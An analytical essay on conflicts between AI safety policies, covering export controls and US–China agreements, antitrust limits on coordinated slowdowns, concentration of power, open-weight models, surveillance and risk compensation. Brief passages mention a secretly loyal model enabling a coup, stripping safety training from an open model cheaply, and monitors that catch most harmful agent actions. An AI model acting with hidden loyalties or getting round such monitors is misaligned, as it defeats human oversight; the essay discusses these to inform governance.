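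On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The UN could bring in the countries that the MIRI team worries about, including those that might otherwise host forbidden research. It could not easily impose anything on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each can veto a binding Security Council resolution.

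## Which safety measures work against one another?

Some safety measures interfere with others. For example, a government that hides its data centres to protect them from missiles also hides them from inspectors. If two measures each halve a risk and work independently, together they leave 25 per cent of it. If they leave 40 per cent, they interfere with each other, but having both is still better than having one. If they leave 60 per cent, adding the second increases the risk. Some conflicts between AI safety measures make them less effective at reducing risk, while others harm liberty or the balance of power.

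### Export controls and cooperation with China

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls are meant to keep American developers far enough ahead that they can slow down without losing the lead. But they may make China less willing to sign an agreement, and an agreement could provide more time than a lead would.

Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its normal speed, while China continues at full speed. The gap shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so the lead lasts L/(1 − r) months. In that time the slowdown delays American developers by

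(1 − r) × L/(1 − r) = L

months. A six-month lead therefore buys six months of caution, whether the United States spends it on a short halt or a long, slight slowdown.

Suppose, with invented figures, that controls would lengthen the lead from 6 to 12 months, and that an agreement would gain 24 months. If the chance of an agreement is p and the lead is L months, the average time gained is 24p + (1 − p)L. With a 50 per cent chance of an agreement and no controls, that is 15 months. Controls would do better only if they left the chance of an agreement above 25 per cent. But if the chance without controls was only 30 per cent, the average would be 11.4 months, and controls would do slightly better, at 12 months, even if they ruled an agreement out. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely an agreement would be without controls.

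The calculation also assumes that the United States would use its whole lead to proceed more cautiously, which nothing obliges it to do. If it used only half, controls in the 30 per cent case would have to leave the chance of an agreement above 18 per cent.

Critics doubt the value of an American lead over China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, describes how a general worry about AI misuse in 2021 and 2022 became a worry about China in particular, which led to the sweeping controls of October 2022. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, takes the lead more seriously, arguing that only one country can currently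 produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone.

Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. ABC News reports that he compared such a slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is of limited help because the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first such treaty in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China may be less willing to accept a cap that keeps it in second place.

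Chip controls have at least not prevented talks, since the Shenzhen summit went ahead just after the United States tightened them. A better design would make access to chips part of the bargain, as the draft treaty does. The United States could publish a schedule of the chips China may buy in return for each verified step. The offer will lose value as China's own chips improve, so it would be worth making early.

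### Common standards and dispersed power

The day after Amodei published his September essay, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked the plan. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. But he objects to what he calls "a cartel by any other name", in which a handful of dominant companies write the guardrails and decide how fast the technology advances, while governments relax competition law for their benefit.

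Common standards can stop the least careful developer from setting the pace, but whoever writes them can also add requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics.

Gomez's best precedent is the credit rating business. In 1975 the American securities regulator needed reliable bond ratings, so it gave official status to three firms and published no criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Gomez writes that only three firms still had that status 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites an exemption from European competition law that carmakers won in 1985, after arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to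 sell and service.

Having more evaluators could lower standards for AI if each developer chose and paid its own. Credit rating agencies operated in a closed market and were paid by the firms they rated, and opening the market does not remove that conflict of interest. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by the economists Becker and Milbourn, found that the established agencies' ratings became less informative where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

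In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries about pay for another reason, which is that evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks that unless evaluators have government powers behind them, as bank supervisors do, their relationship with Anthropic would probably resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic.

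Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) quotes his objection to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley". But he objects mainly to who writes the standards. In June he had told Fortune (2026) that leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit largely agreed that democracies need to coordinate on them.

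### What competition law already permits

American competition law allows more cooperation than this argument might suggest. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without considering possible benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The table gives a rough guide.

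| What AI companies might do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several lobby together for a legal limit | generally protected |
| Several share safety tests or incident reports | usually the rule of reason |
| Several register a joint research venture | the rule of reason, with no triple damages |
| Several agree on a common pace or release date | at most risk, and possibly illegal per se |
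| All obey a limit that Congress has set | lawful, because they need no agreement |

Safety is a weak antitrust defence for an agreement among AI developers to limit how fast they advance. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the US Supreme Court that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that antitrust law's rule of reason does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful.

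On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The alleged harm is to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. If courts accept this, companies will have a reason to discuss safety cooperation less openly, which would make it harder for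 outsiders to check.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) raises the concern that fear of antitrust cases may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Lawfare proposes that the Department of Justice and the FTC announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A coordinated pause is a harder case, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent it. The competition lawyer Evan Miller is less worried, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes already leave companies more room than the debate over a waiver implies.

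The companies have nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

If Congress set the pace by law, it would avoid most of this conflict, because companies would only have to obey and no rival could accuse them of conspiring. A standards body could answer much of Gomez's objection by publishing its criteria, admitting small developers and academics, and exempting firms too small to be dangerous. Large companies would still lobby the body, but others could watch the process and take part in it.

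### Power within states

Giving governments the authority to set limits could also let a few people in each country control the AI systems, even if a treaty kept the United States and China exactly equal in AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI that replaced them would remove that check. Equality between states might speed up this replacement, because evenly matched rivals would seek an advantage by automating their armies and economies more thoroughly.

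*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power this way. The dangers it identifies include exclusive access to the most capable systems and a model secretly loyal to whoever trained it. Companies could seize power as easily as governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, since they control the data centres, the models and most of the expertise, and can influence millions of users.

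Keeping the strongest models inside a few guarded laboratories protects them from theft, but it also concentrates power, because only the people inside can use them. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access. For example, a legislature and the courts could have the same systems as the executive and use them to check its actions. This spreads power without publishing the models, though it gives thieves more places to attack.

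### Openness and security

Other people would go much further and give everyone access. In the June thread quoted by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard argued that a leading company that keeps its best model for its own research increases a dangerous imbalance of power. He would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". In a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he had warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development could concentrate power enough to undo much of the progress societies had made since the Enlightenment. On this view, wide access is itself a safeguard because more people can find faults, defenders have the same tools as attackers, and nobody has a monopoly worth seizing.

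Most of the industry supports open models, at least in principle. In July 2026 its biggest companies, apart from Anthropic, signed a letter by Nvidia's Jensen Huang in favour of models whose weights anyone can download (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Nvidia would gain from open models because people who run their own need chips.

The case for wide access depends on defence keeping up with attack. Suppose a billion people have a model and one in ten million of them would use it to attempt mass murder. That is 100 people. If defences stopped each attempt 99 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

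1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Society can live with that rate for fraud, but not for engineered pandemics. A developer's own safeguards would not help much once the weights were public. In 2023 Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200, and nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

Publishing other things is less dangerous. Test results let outsiders check a developer's claims, and the main objections are that they can show attackers what works and inform rivals in a race. Computer security addresses the first problem with a compromise in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. AI evaluators could do the same, but this works poorly for open-weight models because people running old copies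 may never install the repair.

Some models may be safe enough to publish if they never learn the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model's other abilities did not suffer, and it resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. But it could still use such information when it was supplied in a prompt. A superintelligent system might also work out what its developers had left out, so this method suits narrower or weaker models. Publishing those models probably does a lot to disperse power, with little loss of security.

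### Monitoring and liberty

Suleyman and Bhaskar describe containment as a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia, though they do not claim to know that the path exists. If powerful technology spreads without control, somebody will eventually use it to cause a disaster. If governments prevent this by watching everyone, they create a police state. Giving up new technology altogether would lead to stagnation, which Suleyman and Bhaskar also consider a disaster.

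In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a technology let almost anyone destroy a city, only extremely effective policing could prevent such attacks. To illustrate what safety might require in such a world, he imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers continuously analysing the recordings. He stresses how badly a government could abuse this surveillance.

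A strict ban on superintelligence could lead to more false accusations against individuals as algorithms improved and smaller computers became dangerous. Suppose a government screened a million owners of powerful computers, ten of whom were doing forbidden research. A system that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would accuse about 10,000 innocent people. If dangerous work still needed one of a thousand large data centres, the same error rate would produce only about ten false accusations, and these would be against companies rather than people at home.

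Limits on research also create a problem by restricting what people may say. In 1979 the American government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The case suggests that a democracy can briefly suppress an idea, but not once several people have it.

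The best reply to these worries is that a disaster would reduce liberty too. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and the government later used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which this bulk collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Monitoring that a government designs calmly before a disaster could be narrower and more effective than what it would introduce in a panic.

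The same law contains a useful safeguard, an expiry date on the power behind the phone programme. Congress therefore had to reconsider that power in 2015, and it ended the bulk collection. Monitoring of AI could also expire unless legislators renewed it. It could cover chips and data centres instead of people, and inspectors could learn only whether a site complied with the rules. These limits ease the conflict as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Nobody has a comparably good design for when it no longer does, which is an argument for using the time before then to make AI safe.

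### Visible safeguards and vigilance

Extra safeguards can also make people less careful and create new dangers. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), political scientist Scott Sagan's study of these problems in the American nuclear forces, describes a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bomber had been monitoring an early-warning radar station so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell commanders whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If the bomber had hit the station, both would have gone silent, and the safeguard would have made an accident look like a Soviet attack.

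In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan explains why more guards might make nuclear sites less secure. He points to common-cause failure, people leaving the work to others, and overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. Extra guards can also become threats themselves. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief, the chance that at least one is willing is about 1 per cent with ten guards and about 10 per cent with 100. Every evaluator or supervisor with access to a model's weights adds a similar risk.

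Evidence from other fields is mixed. Aschenbrenner and Biehl spent three years comparing Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as the others. But Cohen and Einav (2003), who studied seat-belt laws in American states, found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully, and the laws saved lives. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested people on a simulated flight with an automated warning system. When the system failed to report a problem, teams of two were as likely to miss it as people working alone.

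James Hedlund's review of this research, *Risky Business* (2000), gives four conditions that make people more likely to compensate for a safeguard by taking more risk: they know it is there, it affects them directly, they have something to gain from the extra risk, and nobody restricts their behaviour. An AI company racing its competitors could easily meet all four. Suppose it installs a monitor that stops 90 per cent of its agents' harmful actions. If it then gives the agents five times as much risky work, harm falls by only half, and with ten times as much it does not fall.

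Making safeguards less visible would help with the first condition, but the public needs to see them. The fourth condition is easier to change. A regulator could limit what a company's agents may do until the company has shown that total harm has fallen, not just that its new monitor works. Companies could also keep human reviewers alert by adding known bad actions to the work they review, much as airport scanners occasionally show security staff images of fake weapons. A reviewer who misses these planted actions is probably missing real ones, and the company would find out before an accident.
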